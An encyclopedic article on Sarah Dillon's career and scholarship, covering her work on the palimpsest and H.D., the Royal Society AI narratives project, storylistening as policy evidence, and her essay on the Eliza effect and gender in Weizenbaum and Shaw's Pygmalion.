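# Sarah Dillon: her career and her work on literature, stories and artificial intelligence

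## Career and early work: the palimpsest, deconstruction and contemporary fiction

Sarah Dillon is a literary scholar and broadcaster who holds the chair of Literature and the Public Humanities at the University of Cambridge. She works on the literature, film and philosophy of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and her central interest is what people can come to know through stories. She began her career writing about contemporary fiction and deconstruction, the way of reading that the French philosopher Jacques Derrida developed. Since the late 2010s, much of her writing has been about artificial intelligence: the stories people tell about intelligent machines, the use of stories as evidence in policy, and what the mathematician Alan Turing read and the fiction he wrote.

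### Career

Dillon read English at Clare College, Cambridge, and graduated in 1998. She took an M.A. in Philosophy and Literature at the University of Warwick in 1999 and a D.Phil. in English at the University of Sussex in 2004, according to her Cambridge profile, *Prof. Sarah Dillon*. From 2006 to 2014 she taught at the University of St Andrews, first as Lecturer and then as Senior Lecturer in Contemporary Literature.

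Dillon joined the Cambridge Faculty of English in 2014. According to an older university profile, *Prof Sarah Dillon*, her first post there was University Lecturer in Literature and Film, and she was seconded to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), Cambridge's interdisciplinary AI research centre, to direct its programme on AI, narratives and justice. An author biography on the bookselling site AbeBooks, *Sarah Dillon*, dates her chair to 1 October 2021. She certainly held it by June 2022, when an Oxford events page, OxTalks' *Professor Sarah Dillon*, listed her as a professor for a talk on *Storylistening*, her book with Claire Craig about stories as evidence.

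She began broadcasting in 2013, when BBC Radio 3 and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a British public funder, chose her as a New Generation Thinker. From 2014 to 2016 she presented the Close Reading feature on Radio 4's *Open Book*. Close reading, the detailed analysis of a text's wording, form and structure as evidence for a claim about it, has remained her basic method. She co-created, wrote and presented *Literary Pursuits*, a Radio 3 documentary series, from 2016 to 2019. Between 2017 and 2020 she also managed Cambridge's partnership with the BBC on the National Short Story Award.

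Dillon has chaired the British Association for Contemporary Literary Studies, directed Cambridge's AHRC doctoral training partnership and sat on the management board of the Bennett Institute for Public Policy. She held a Leverhulme Research Fellowship in 2024–25, and in 2026 the English Association invited her to become a Fellow. She currently serves on the management committee of CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, and on the advisory board of the Leverhulme Centre for Humanity and Space, and belongs to the advisory network of Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies. She is General Editor of the book series *Contemporary Writers: Critical Essays* and sits on the editorial boards of the journals *Public Humanities*, *C21* and the *Journal of Social and Cultural Possibilities*.

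### The palimpsest

Dillon's doctoral thesis and her first book, *The Palimpsest: Literature, Criticism, Theory* (2007), both concern the palimpsest, a manuscript sheet from which someone has erased one text to write another. The Greek word means "scraped again". According to *Von der Schichtung zur Palimpsestierung*, a German survey of the term by Malinowski, Nebelin and Sandten (2021), scribes washed the ink off with wine or nettle juice, rubbed the sheet with pumice or eggshells, or scraped it with a blade. The practice peaked between about 400 and 800, and some 4.5 per cent of surviving manuscripts from that period contain reused pages. Scribes usually reused sheets out of thrift, when the old book was damaged or its language or script had become unreadable. The surviving manuscripts do not support an older theory that Christians reused parchment to destroy pagan works.

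Later readers care about palimpsests because the erasure often failed. As Dillon (2007) explains in *Palimpsesting*, an article on the American poet H.D., iron left in the old ink reacted with oxygen over the centuries, and the first text reappeared as a reddish-brown trace. Nineteenth-century editors sped up the process with chemicals. The result is a page on which two unrelated texts are interwoven.

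In "The Palimpsest", a section of *Suspiria de Profundis* (1845), the essayist Thomas De Quincey compared the human brain to a palimpsest: each new layer of thought and feeling seems to bury the last, yet none is ever lost. Dillon (2005), in *Re-inscribing De Quincey's palimpsest*, credits him with having "inaugurated" the concept. She cites Plutarch's earlier comparison of a tyrant to a sheet that scribes had reused too often, but argues that De Quincey was the first to speak of "the palimpsest" in general and to develop the figure at length, and that other writers then took it up. The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives her some support. *Thomas De Quincey and the Palimpsest of Empire* (2020) points out that the dictionary's earliest example of the word's extended sense is De Quincey's sentence about the brain.

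De Quincey also had a private reason to want nothing lost, the death of his sister Elizabeth when he was a child. *The Palimpsestuous Face of the Other* (Yebra, 2019) quotes Dillon's argument that the palimpsest of the mind was for De Quincey a "resurrective fantasy", a way to bring her back. On this reading, he refused to let her go gradually, as in ordinary mourning, and kept her whole in a part of his mind that Dillon, borrowing a term from psychoanalysis, calls a "crypt".

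Dillon calls the relation between the two texts "palimpsestuous", a word the French critic Gérard Genette borrowed from Philippe Lejeune and used for the practice of reading two or more texts in the light of one another. Her use depends on her definition of the palimpsest as "an involuted phenomenon where otherwise unrelated texts are involved and entangled". Involuted means folded in on itself, and "otherwise unrelated" separates her idea from influence, which runs from an earlier writer to a later one who has read the earlier writer's work. Genette's main subject was a relation of that sort, in which a later text transforms or imitates a previous one. But the seventh-century scribe who copied Augustine over Cicero's *De re publica* did so because he needed the parchment, not to answer Cicero.

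Dillon argues that a palimpsest only appears to have depth, because both texts lie on one surface, where they interrupt each other and a reader has to deal with both at once. Simple layering is therefore the wrong picture too, since strata in the ground are separate and an archaeologist removes one to reach the next.

Dillon's version of the palimpsest is truer to the manuscripts than Genette's on one point. Malinowski and colleagues object that Genette expected a new, third meaning to arise where two texts cross, although the two writings on a real palimpsest are mostly independent in content. Dillon includes that independence in her definition and accepts that the reader must then make the connection. Colletti (2020) quotes her book in *Overwriting*, where she describes palimpsestuous reading as "an inventive process of creating relations where there may, or should, be none."

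### A worked example: H.D.'s "Murex"

*Palimpsesting* applies the concept to "Murex", the central story of H.D.'s *Palimpsest* (1926). The story follows the thoughts of a poet, Raymonde Ransome, through one afternoon in London. Ten years earlier, during the First World War, a woman named Mavis took Raymonde's husband, Freddie. Now a visitor, Ermentrude, has lost her lover to Mavis too.

When the story opens, Raymonde is trying to forget, and London helps her because everything there runs together in a half-light. Dillon shows this effort failing in the prose, where the word "feet", repeated four times over, keeps interrupting. The feet are those of soldiers marching to Victoria and the war. Dillon then compares Ermentrude's effect on Raymonde to that of the editors' chemicals on parchment, because Ermentrude brings the buried past to the surface. Raymonde discovers that by burying her anger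 at Mavis she has kept her memory of Freddie intact. "Mavis had blighted Freddie," H.D. writes. "She had saved him." The feet then return as metrical feet when Raymonde starts to compose a poem, whose lines interrupt her thoughts much as the marching did.

An earlier critic, Deborah Kelly Kloepfer, had treated the merging and blurring in "Murex" as a quality of the palimpsest itself. Dillon disagrees. She argues that in the opening pages things merge and Raymonde sees none of them clearly. After the visit, Raymonde sees two things at once and can tell them apart, as when she looks at Botticelli's *Primavera* and perceives another Botticelli behind it. For Dillon, only the second state is palimpsestuous. The distinction is useful because it gives the term most of its precision, but the story fits it slightly less neatly than she suggests. Dillon says that words of layering fill the text from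 the Botticelli passage onward, but her own page references place one of her examples, "under-strata", seven pages before it.

The second half of the article turns to biography. H.D. had wartime losses much like Raymonde's, and many critics have read the book as disguised autobiography. In 1933 H.D. told her partner Bryher that she needed to write the war years "straight, as history, no frills". Dillon points out that a murex is a sea snail with a frilled shell, and she takes the title as a hint that every life story has frills, because memory and narrative add them. Her evidence is Raymonde's poem, which grows out of the afternoon's events and could pass for a message to Ermentrude about Mavis. But the poem also draws on a picture on a rug, on other poets and on the sound of the words, and writing it changes the afternoon. A critic who looks only for H.D.'s life in "Murex" therefore reads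 just one of its two texts.

H.D. chose the title *Palimpsest* herself, so a reading based on palimpsests was always likely to fit. A novel such as Ian McEwan's *Atonement*, which Dillon discusses in her book, is a harder test. Also, if readers invent the relations they find, they need a way to tell a good invention from a fanciful one. Dillon calls the process "risky" and asks readers to stay aware of the danger, but the article offers no test beyond that.

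### How critics received it

Reviewers praised *The Palimpsest* in extracts from several journals reprinted on the bookseller BookCurl's page for the book. Christopher Whalen, in *The Review of English Studies*, called it "a worthy rival" to Genette's, and the *Modern Language Review* admired how Dillon ranged across disciplines while keeping to her one metaphor. Extracts chosen to sell a book will be favourable, so scholars who have since used the idea are a better guide to where it is open to dispute.

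Malinowski and colleagues find Dillon's history of the metaphor convincing, except for what they call a remarkable gap in the Middle Ages, the period from which most surviving palimpsests date. In *The Palimpsest as a Double Structure of Memory*, De Groote (2014) discusses De Quincey alongside Thomas Carlyle and divides the concept of the palimpsest in two. According to Yebra, the "palimpsestuous" in this division is figurative and literary, while the "palimpsestic" is literal, material and the product of critical reflection.

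Lene Johannessen disagrees more fundamentally. Yebra notes that Johannessen sees the palimpsest as a figure for what memory can never recover. Much in the history of the manuscripts supports her. In 53 BC Cicero received a letter from a friend on a reused sheet. He could see that an earlier text had been rubbed out but not what it said, and he teased his friend about what it might have been. Attempts at recovery could also do harm. The chemicals that the librarian Angelo Mai used in the nineteenth century turned his manuscripts blackish brown and partly destroyed them. Dillon's emphasis on resurrection suits "Murex" and De Quincey, who wanted his sister back, but it works less well when the erased text cannot be recovered.

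Other writers have still taken up the idea. Yebra applies it to the memory of a dead war poet in Alan Hollinghurst's novel *The Stranger's Child*, and a later article by Yebra on James Cahill's *Tiepolo Blue* draws on Dillon's work for the palimpsest as a "relational event". Colletti, a curator, recommends a "palimpsestuous" attitude to people who organise art biennials. Here the word means something close to an openness to suppressed histories, which is far from its original connection with parchment.

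### Deconstruction, feminism and film

The publisher's description of *The Palimpsest*, on Sack's page for the book, presents the palimpsest as a model for the relationship between theory and traditional criticism, which many critics at the time kept apart. Dillon calls writing that mixes the two "theoretical criticism", and the theory is mainly Derrida's.

Deconstruction starts from pairs of opposites in which one term ranks above the other. Derrida's best-known example is speech and writing. He argued that Western philosophers had preferred speech. The translator's introduction to Derrida's *Dissemination* explains that they did so because speaker and listener are present together, which makes the meaning seem present too. Writing seems a poor substitute because it still works when its author is absent. Derrida replied that speech depends on this supposed defect, since a word can mean something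 only if other people can repeat it, elsewhere and later, without the first speaker. A deconstructive reader looks for a pair like this in a text, notes which term the author ranks higher, and shows from the wording that it depends on the other.

In her essay on H.D., Dillon applies the same steps to the pair of straight history and fictional frills. H.D. ranks history first, but Dillon uses H.D.'s own title and prose to show that the history never appears without the frills. Dillon treats time the same way. H.D.'s character Raymonde wants the past to be over, but her present has meaning for her only as part of that past.

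Dillon applied these interests to film in *Deconstruction, Feminism, Film*, which Edinburgh University Press published in 2018. The book built on several shorter pieces. In 2015 she published an essay on deconstruction and film in a volume about the critic J. Hillis Miller, and another on the place of literature in the film *My Life Without Me*. "Derrida and the Question of 'Woman'" followed in 2017. Many feminist critics found Derrida useful because deconstruction can unsettle ranked pairs such as man and woman. Others distrusted him because they thought "woman" in his writing was often a figure for something in philosophy and had little to do with actual women.

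### Contemporary novelists

Dillon also wrote essays about living British novelists, and through these she moved steadily towards speculative fiction. The first, in 2007, was on *The Flood*, Maggie Gee's novel about a drowning city. In 2015 she and Caroline Edwards co-edited *Maggie Gee: Critical Essays*. Her chapter discusses *The Ice People*, Gee's novel set in a future ice age, in relation to "reproductive futurism", the critic Lee Edelman's term for a politics justified by appeal to the Child.

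In 2011 Dillon edited *David Mitchell: Critical Essays*, the first of her volumes on single authors. The same year she published an article on Mitchell's *Ghostwritten*, a chain of linked stories with narrators in several countries. She analysed its structure through chaos, complexity and autopoiesis, the biologists' term for a system that produces and maintains itself. She also published an essay in *Science Fiction Studies* on Michel Faber's *Under the Skin*. Faber's heroine is an alien who collects hitchhikers in the Scottish Highlands for their meat, and her people use the word "human" only for themselves. Dillon's essay, whose title begins with the quotation "It is a Question of Words, Therefore", is about "becoming-animal", the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's idea about the unstable border between people and other creatures.

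This fiction already included intelligent machines. One of the voices in *Ghostwritten* is an artificial intelligence that phones a late-night radio show, and households in *The Ice People* keep robots.

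## Stories about AI and their use as evidence in policy

AI became Dillon's main subject after Cambridge seconded her to CFI, where she directed the programme AI: Narratives and Justice. According to her CogX speaker biography, *Dr Sarah Dillon*, the programme investigated the cultural contexts that shape how people perceive and develop AI, and the consequences for diversity, social justice and "cognitive justice" (fair treatment for different kinds of knowledge).

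Two of Dillon's closest collaborators worked at the centre. Stephen Cave, its executive director, has a PhD in philosophy and spent ten years in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat, according to the bookseller Abbey's. Kanta Dihal, a postdoctoral researcher, works on science communication and science fiction. A third close collaborator, Claire Craig, was Chief Science Policy Officer at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Craig, who trained as a geophysicist, had been Director of the Government Office for Science, so she knew from experience how ministers get their evidence.

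### The Royal Society report

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and the Royal Society ran the AI narratives project together. The project grew out of questions that members of the public raised when the Society consulted them about machine learning. CFI describes AI as arriving "pre-loaded with meaning", because people imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build them.

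The team reported its results in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (November 2018). It defined AI narratives as portrayals of any machine, or hybrid such as a cyborg, that people have credited with intelligence. The definition covers Terminator films, newspaper articles and advertisements for voice assistants. The team studied fiction and non-fiction together because it thought both affect how scientists research AI, how the public receives it and how governments regulate it.

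The material came from four workshops with more than 150 participants. The first, on 16 May 2017, covered the history of stories about intelligent machines. Two weeks later, scientists who had been through the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change discussed what people working on AI could learn from those arguments. In July 2017 the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan spoke at a two-day meeting on myth and reality. Journalists, a graphic artist and a government official joined the last workshop, on 3 May 2018. The Royal Society released the report on 11 December. Its announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), led with the call for more variety in popular culture.

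The team found that storytellers usually give intelligent machines human bodies. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings as like themselves. They also imagine machines doing human jobs, and films need actors. As a result, the machines tend to have a sex, often an exaggerated one, as with the muscular Terminator or the beautiful Ava in *Ex Machina*.

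Popular stories also go to extremes, and each hope has a matching fear. AI might free people from work or make them obsolete, and it might keep them company or cut them off from one another. Whether a story is hopeful or fearful depends largely on whether humans seem to be in control. Gabriel Recchia, a Cambridge researcher, analysed a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control was a recurring theme in AI films.

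The team worried most about how far these stories were from the actual technology. If people expect too much, a bubble forms and then bursts. In 1954, for example, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting him decades later. If people fear the wrong things, they may overlook biased decisions and lost privacy, or press for rules that stifle useful work. However, some participants at one workshop thought that fear of nuclear disaster had helped, because it made engineers take safety seriously from early on.

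In this part of the report, the team wrote that human-like AI might take "decades or centuries", if it was possible at all, and used that estimate to judge which stories were far-fetched. AI has advanced much faster since then, and some stories that looked like distractions in 2018 now look closer to the real technology.

The team also found that a small number of people tell most of the well-known stories. Women and people of colour are less likely to write them or to be their heroes, and pictures of robots tend to show white plastic men. Money is part of the reason. The director Lana Wachowski complained that studios approve films that resemble earlier successes, which is how the Terminator franchise could shape public ideas of AI from 1984 onwards. Other stories reach fewer people, such as *Conceiving Ada*, Lynn Hershman Leeson's 1997 film in which the AI researcher is a woman and the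 AI takes the form of a dog and a bird.

In its recommendations, the team rejected trying to control public narratives as "neither achievable nor desirable". It asked people who write or speak about AI to be open about uncertainty, to find images other than the humanoid robot, such as an ant colony, and to bring in more kinds of author. It also wanted researchers and the public to talk to each other more often, and cited citizens' juries on automated decisions as a model.

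The report is a good guide to what informed people thought in 2018, but it is weak evidence that stories change policy. The team described it as a record of workshops, not a systematic review. It gives no example of an AI law that a film or news story changed. Its stronger claims would have needed support from two studies that it lists among its ideas for future research, a survey of science fiction's influence on AI researchers and a study of a decade of media coverage.

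### *AI Narratives* and the missing stories

Cave, Dihal and Dillon edited the project's scholarly book, *AI Narratives: A History of Imaginative Thinking about Intelligent Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in 2020. It places present-day hopes and fears in a history that starts with Homer's *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has golden attendants that can think and speak. One chapter covers the medieval legend of Albertus Magnus's android, and in another Recchia applies his computer analysis to films. The Royal Society team referred readers to the book for discussion of modern fiction on themes that include immortality, parenting, enslavement and war.

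Dillon wrote one of the later chapters, "Artificial Intelligence and the Sovereign-Governance Game", with Michael Dillon. It is about political rule, a subject of much fiction. The Royal Society team identified Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs called Minds run a whole society, as the most sustained treatment of government by AI.

The project was limited to the English-speaking West, and mostly to Britain. The team admitted this in the report and gave Japan as a contrast. Japanese stories also tend to give AI a body, but the machine is more often a friend or a tool than a servant. The best-known example is Doraemon, a blue robot cat. Japanese children grow up with Doraemon, which suggests that picturing AI as the Terminator is a local habit rather than the natural way to imagine it. By the time the report appeared, CFI had started a follow-up project, Global AI Narratives,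 with Dihal as principal investigator and money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

Other researchers have since asked which stories are missing. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb summarises a study in which she, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling interviewed scholars from several disciplines. The scholars saw a gap between the everyday reality of AI and the dominant stories, which are about threats or easy technical fixes. One spoke of a "story crisis". The study supports the Royal Society team's view that the range of stories is too narrow. But it relies on expert opinion, so it cannot show how the missing stories would affect public attitudes or policy.

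### From storytelling to storylistening

Dillon and Craig then asked what a government could learn from stories. Dillon began this work for the Royal Society with *The Function of Stories*, in which she searched fields from cognitive psychology to computer science for theories of what stories do besides entertain. Dillon and Craig's book, *Storylistening: Narrative Evidence and Public Reasoning*, followed in November 2021, and they discussed it with the economist Diane Coyle at the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's online launch, *Storylistening* (2021).

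Dillon and Craig define a story as a causal account of a system with agents in it. This includes novels, companies' accounts of themselves and rumours on social media. *Storylistening* (2022), their article on climate change, explains that narrative evidence is the evidence experts produce by studying such stories and how people engage with them. Storylistening means gathering that evidence to inform a public decision, always alongside other kinds of evidence.

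*From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence* (Dillon, Craig and Tasker, 2026) contrasts storylistening with storytelling to persuade. A scientist who describes one flooded family to win support for a climate policy already knows what the audience should conclude, whereas an official who uses storylistening has a question they cannot yet answer.

In a talk at the Oxford Martin School in June 2022, Craig explained how a basic exercise would work. Officials start with a policy problem they already have. Experts then look for existing stories that bear on it, including obscure ones, and use four functions of stories to draw out what is relevant. They summarise the results, so that, in Dillon's example, nobody has to get the prime minister to read Jane Austen before a meeting. An advisory committee then considers the summary together with the science and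 the statistics.

Dillon leaves out the most common defence of fiction, that it makes readers more empathetic and therefore better people. She told the Oxford audience that, because she found no good evidence for this claim, she had written "a kind of polemic against empathy", later toned down for the book's first chapter. Leaving this defence out was sensible, because a minister can more easily ignore a novel's effect on its readers' character than a possibility that the minister's own advisers have missed.

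### The four functions applied to AI

AI is one of the book's four policy areas, along with climate change, the economy and nuclear power. The first function of stories is to supply points of view, which matter because how officials frame a problem determines what evidence they look for. If they picture AI as a humanoid robot, they will ask about robots. Dillon suggested at Oxford that officials look at fiction about alien intelligences, where minds come in many forms. This could direct discussion towards automated systems spread across many computers and institutions, whose harms and benefits are easier to overlook.

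Stories also create collective identities, since groups form partly around the stories they share. One such group is AI researchers, whom Dillon has interviewed about their reading. In *Storylistening*, a commentary for the *Journal of the British Academy*, Dillon and Craig (2022) list career choice and ethical thinking among the things that stories influence in this group. This could help an official who wants to know how researchers might respond to a new rule.

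Dillon and Craig's boldest claim is that a novel can work like a climate model, which leaves out most of the world and keeps the relations that matter for a particular question. Austen's novels, for example, model the social rules of middle-class life in early nineteenth-century England and leave out war and colonialism. A reader reasons about the story and then applies the conclusion to the real world, which Dillon and Craig call "surrogative reasoning".

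For AI, Craig proposed using stories about workplace decisions that many people and machines make together. Officials planning rules for AI in welfare or policing could look in these stories for new kinds of company or new ways to organise labour, and compare them with what they know from elsewhere. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" would also suit the method. Its characters depend on a single vast system, and worship it, until it fails. An official could use the story to ask who would still know how to do the work if a real system stopped, but not to judge how likely that is.

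The last function is anticipation. Dillon and Craig want policymakers to commission studies of lesser-known stories about the future of AI and to give people opportunities to invent new ones. Dillon tried the second approach with Olivia Belton for a 2021 article on autonomous flight. They used a collaborative storytelling game to assess people's assumptions about the future.

A warning about charismatic stories, which draw attention away from everything around them, runs through all four. Dillon and Craig call the resulting gaps "narrative deficits". Their example is the red-eyed Terminator that often appears beside news about AI. Some readers dismiss the picture as fiction, while others conclude at once that it will distort the debate. Dillon and Craig consider both reactions unexamined, although the second is close to the Royal Society report's complaint. So by 2022 Dillon had become more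 careful, treating the effect of a frightening image as something for experts to investigate case by case.

### Nuclear weapons, space and PINE

Dillon and Craig have since tested the method with Alex Tasker of the University of Bristol, in short projects on British nuclear policy and on space. For the nuclear project, an advisory board commissioned ten papers of no more than 1,500 words each, and the team interviewed seven practitioners about what they needed to know. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy lists the European Space Agency and the Government Office for Science among the members of the space project's steering group. The space team published its report, *Reading the Stars*, in September 2024.

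Craig reports in *Plural, Innovative and Novel Evidence (PINE) in Debate and Action* that British news coverage undersells the country's strengths in space, partly because journalists like stories of noble failure. Fiction about the future suggested that officials should think harder about sovereignty shared across networks, a subject current national policy neglects. Stories of ships, space stations and colonies also showed how quickly a small group far from home forms its own rules. A fairly closed community of nuclear weapons specialists still relied on a few twentieth-century stories, such as fixed accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and tended to treat the nuclear danger separately from climate change.

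The finding about nuclear specialists is the most useful of these, because it concerns the people who give the advice. They could hardly have noticed it by rerunning their own models. The point about isolated groups is less surprising, and a historian or an anthropologist could have told the space team much the same.

PINE, the term in Craig's title, stands for plural, innovative and novel evidence, and it widens the argument beyond stories. Dillon, Craig, Tasker and Milo Harries made the general case in June 2025 in *The Case for PINE*. They object to the habit of consulting only economists about finance or only geologists about volcanoes, and argue that the policy question should decide which disciplines take part. Dillon and Craig had earlier checked the 269 names listed as chapter authors in a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel and found none from the humanities.

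### Who chooses the stories, and can they mislead?

The Oxford audience raised the main difficulties in 2022. One questioner pointed out that publishers and studios prefer what has sold before, so the stories available to study are already a biased sample. Dillon replied that this is why experts are necessary. Anyone can mention the Terminator, but a specialist also knows *Conceiving Ada*. Someone asked a similar question about whose stories get told, and the answer was that experts must seek out the neglected ones. Relying on experts deals with the market's bias, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever picks them. Literary critics' political views often shape their methods. A critic summarising economic ideas in fiction would have to be equally fair to Edward Bellamy's socialist utopia and to Ayn Rand's novels, and many would find that hard.

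Another member of the audience thought the framework too static, because a story changes with the teller and the occasion. Craig answered that a government in a pandemic quickly needs whatever already exists. She added that they had begun to consider stories that people create during public consultations. A student then asked what the method's blind spots were and why people found it so seductive. The quick first reply was that it is rigorous, not seductive. Proponents of a method that warns against attractive stories should have a better answer about their own method's appeal.

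In the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's podcast *Why are stories important for society?* (2023), Dillon discussed how a single story can mislead, as in the scare over the MMR vaccine, when individual cases distorted the whole debate. Her test is whether an anecdote has "metonymic legitimacy", meaning that it fairly represents the wider pattern. The term comes from metonymy, in which a part stands for a whole, as "the crown" stands for the royal family. Dillon says the only real way to find out whether an anecdote passes is to compare it with the other evidence.

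The test works well for vaccines, where there are good statistics. It is much less help with complex systems about which there is no scientific knowledge yet, which is where Dillon and Craig think stories matter most. For example, there is little to check stories about the long-term future of AI against. Their examples of successful anticipation have a related weakness, because critics who know how events turned out can always find a novel that fits. Dillon, for instance, credits Don DeLillo's novels of the 1990s with anticipating the financial fragility that became obvious a decade later. A fairer test would be to choose the novels before checking them against events, and to count the misses as well.

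There is also little sign so far that storylistening has changed a decision. The University of Cambridge's *AI narratives*, a page about the project's impact, mentions work with Boeing and UNESCO and states that the research alerted policymakers to the influence of stories, but names no policy that changed as a result. A House of Lords committee praised the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence as an excellent example of collaboration across disciplines, in a passage quoted in slides from the centre's *Global AI Narratives*, but this did not commit the government to anything. The Centre for Public Impact, a policy organisation, has drawn on *Storylistening* in its own work on stories.

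The clearest case of a story affecting policy came about without experts. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the Covid-19 pandemic, said that the film *Contagion* had helped him see the importance of securing vaccines early. Dillon and Craig use this to show that politicians already rely on stories and should do so more carefully. Their point is fair, though *Contagion* might as easily have misled him. In February 2026 Dillon spoke on a panel marking a new edition of *LSE Public Policy Review*, the journal that published her paper with Craig and Tasker. According to LSE's *Narratives in policy-making* (2026), another speaker, Baroness Sharon White, said that narrative can now block good policy in education and criminal justice. Her remark supports studying stories closely, but it also gives officials reason to be wary of giving them a larger role in policy.

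### What Dillon has said about AI risk and policy

Dillon's public comments on AI policy are mainly about how people discuss AI. According to CFI's page on her, she countered media sensationalism and argued for more varied stories about AI on Radio 4's *Today* programme on 27 December 2017. At Oxford she said that stories about humanoid machines like the Terminator are "possibly much less useful" for public reasoning than stories about distributed systems. In the 2023 podcast she wanted to know what the mainstream media lead the public to believe about AI, and how those beliefs affect how people receive new AI technologies.

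These statements do not include a view on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, how developers should align it or which regulations a government should pass. Dillon does supervise a doctoral project on the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The student is using AI narratives to analyse the problem's complexity and complement research on AI strategy, and any conclusions will be the student's own.

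## The Eliza effect, gender and the language of chatbots

The 2018 Royal Society report dealt mainly with misleading stories in films and the press. Two years later, Dillon turned to the language that AI researchers use about their own programs. This language encourages the Eliza effect, people's tendency to read more understanding into a computer's output than is warranted. The effect is named after ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that historians usually count as the first chatbot.

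### ELIZA and its users

ELIZA rearranges the user's own words. Weizenbaum (1966) explains the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scans the sentence from left to right and finds the keyword "you". One rule for that keyword applies to any sentence in which "me" follows "you", and splits it into four parts, here "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". Another rule puts the third part into a ready-made question, "What makes you think I hate you". The rules would work the same way with another verb, because they don't depend on its meaning. If the program finds no keyword, it prints a remark with no content or returns to something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman talks about her boyfriend and her father, then types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend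 making her come there. The program produces this apparently insightful reply by reusing an earlier line.

The rules came in a separate script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. Shrager recounts in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) that Weizenbaum chose a therapist because one can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". Users still took the program seriously. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Anyone can now try the program, because Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, found an original printout in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running again on an emulated IBM 7094.

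The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the effect its standard definition in 1995, in a preface to *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*. He described a susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", and treated the name as already in use. His example was a program that supposedly made an analogy between heat flowing through a metal bar and water flowing through a pipe. In a passage that Harkness (2017) quotes in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review*, Hofstadter objected that the program had no concepts at all. He also listed false conclusions that readers draw from reports about such programs, including that computers understand the physical world, reason abstractly and make scientific discoveries.

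### Dillon's 2020 essay

In *The Eliza Effect and Its Dangers* (2020), Dillon starts from an inconsistency in Hofstadter's preface. Hofstadter calls the distortion "inadvertent", yet he admits that all AI researchers, himself included, want to brag about their programs. They know they cannot openly describe a program as a person, so they leave much ambiguous and let readers draw their own conclusions, "benefiting the researchers, needless to say". Dillon concludes that researchers use the Eliza effect deliberately, as a form of hype. She adds that debunking can be hype too, since Hofstadter was competing with other AI researchers and made his own work look more scientific by exposing their exaggerations.

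She finds a similar inconsistency in Weizenbaum. He wrote his 1966 paper to explain away ELIZA's apparent intelligence, but he gave the program a woman's name. It comes from Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion* (1913) whom a professor of phonetics trains to speak like a lady. Weizenbaum explained that a "teacher" could likewise improve the program's language. Dillon argues that this explanation only repeats the comparison with a person. She links it to what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", names that make a program sound more capable than it is. She suggests that "learning", a word Turing had applied to machines in 1950, may be another.

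Dillon also argues that Weizenbaum's names shift so that the weaker party is always female. The program has a female name, ELIZA, while its programmers are improving it. In the sample conversation it becomes DOCTOR, whom Dillon reads as male, and the user is an unhappy woman whose boyfriend has sent her for help. In the 1976 book, the person taken in by the program is again a woman, the secretary.

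A few examples are a small basis for "always", and the reading of DOCTOR is the weakest of them. Weizenbaum called the program "it", and a doctor can be of either sex. Dillon treats this one as a man because he resembles Shaw's phonetician, Higgins, and because men dominated psychotherapy in the 1960s. The secretary is better evidence, at least for her point about labour, because in the anecdote a man built the program and a woman worked for him. Dillon thinks Weizenbaum produced this pattern by repeating the assumptions of his time without reflection, and that *Pygmalion* could have alerted him to them.

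In the middle part of the essay, Dillon reads the play closely. Higgins bets that he can pass Liza off as a lady. When his friend Pickering asks whether she has feelings, Higgins replies that she has none "that we need bother about". By the third act, Liza keeps track of his appointments and knows where his things are. Dillon follows the verb "make" through the last scene. Higgins asks whether Freddy, whom Liza may marry, can make anything of her, and she replies that she never thought of herself and Freddy making anything of one another. Higgins also boasts that he has made a woman of her. She tells him that if he misses her voice, he can turn on his gramophone: "It's got no feelings to hurt." The critic Nicholas Grene thinks that Liza wins her independence. Dillon is less sure, because Liza is still advising Higgins about his gloves in her final speech and has already telephoned about the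 ham.

Dillon takes from the play, and from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, the idea that societies decide who counts as fully human and exclude people by race, class and gender. Liza says that what separates a lady from a flower girl is "not how she behaves, but how she's treated". This idea is hard to reconcile with the Eliza effect. Hofstadter's definition assumes that there is a fact about how much a program understands, and that users get it wrong. If being human were only a matter of treatment, nobody who treated ELIZA as a person would be making a mistake. Dillon sees the difficulty, writing that the effect both demands critique and challenges its very possibility, but she doesn't resolve it. The play suggests an answer. Liza has feelings whether or not Higgins bothers about them, so he is wrong to treat her as if she had none, which is the opposite of the mistake ELIZA's users made.

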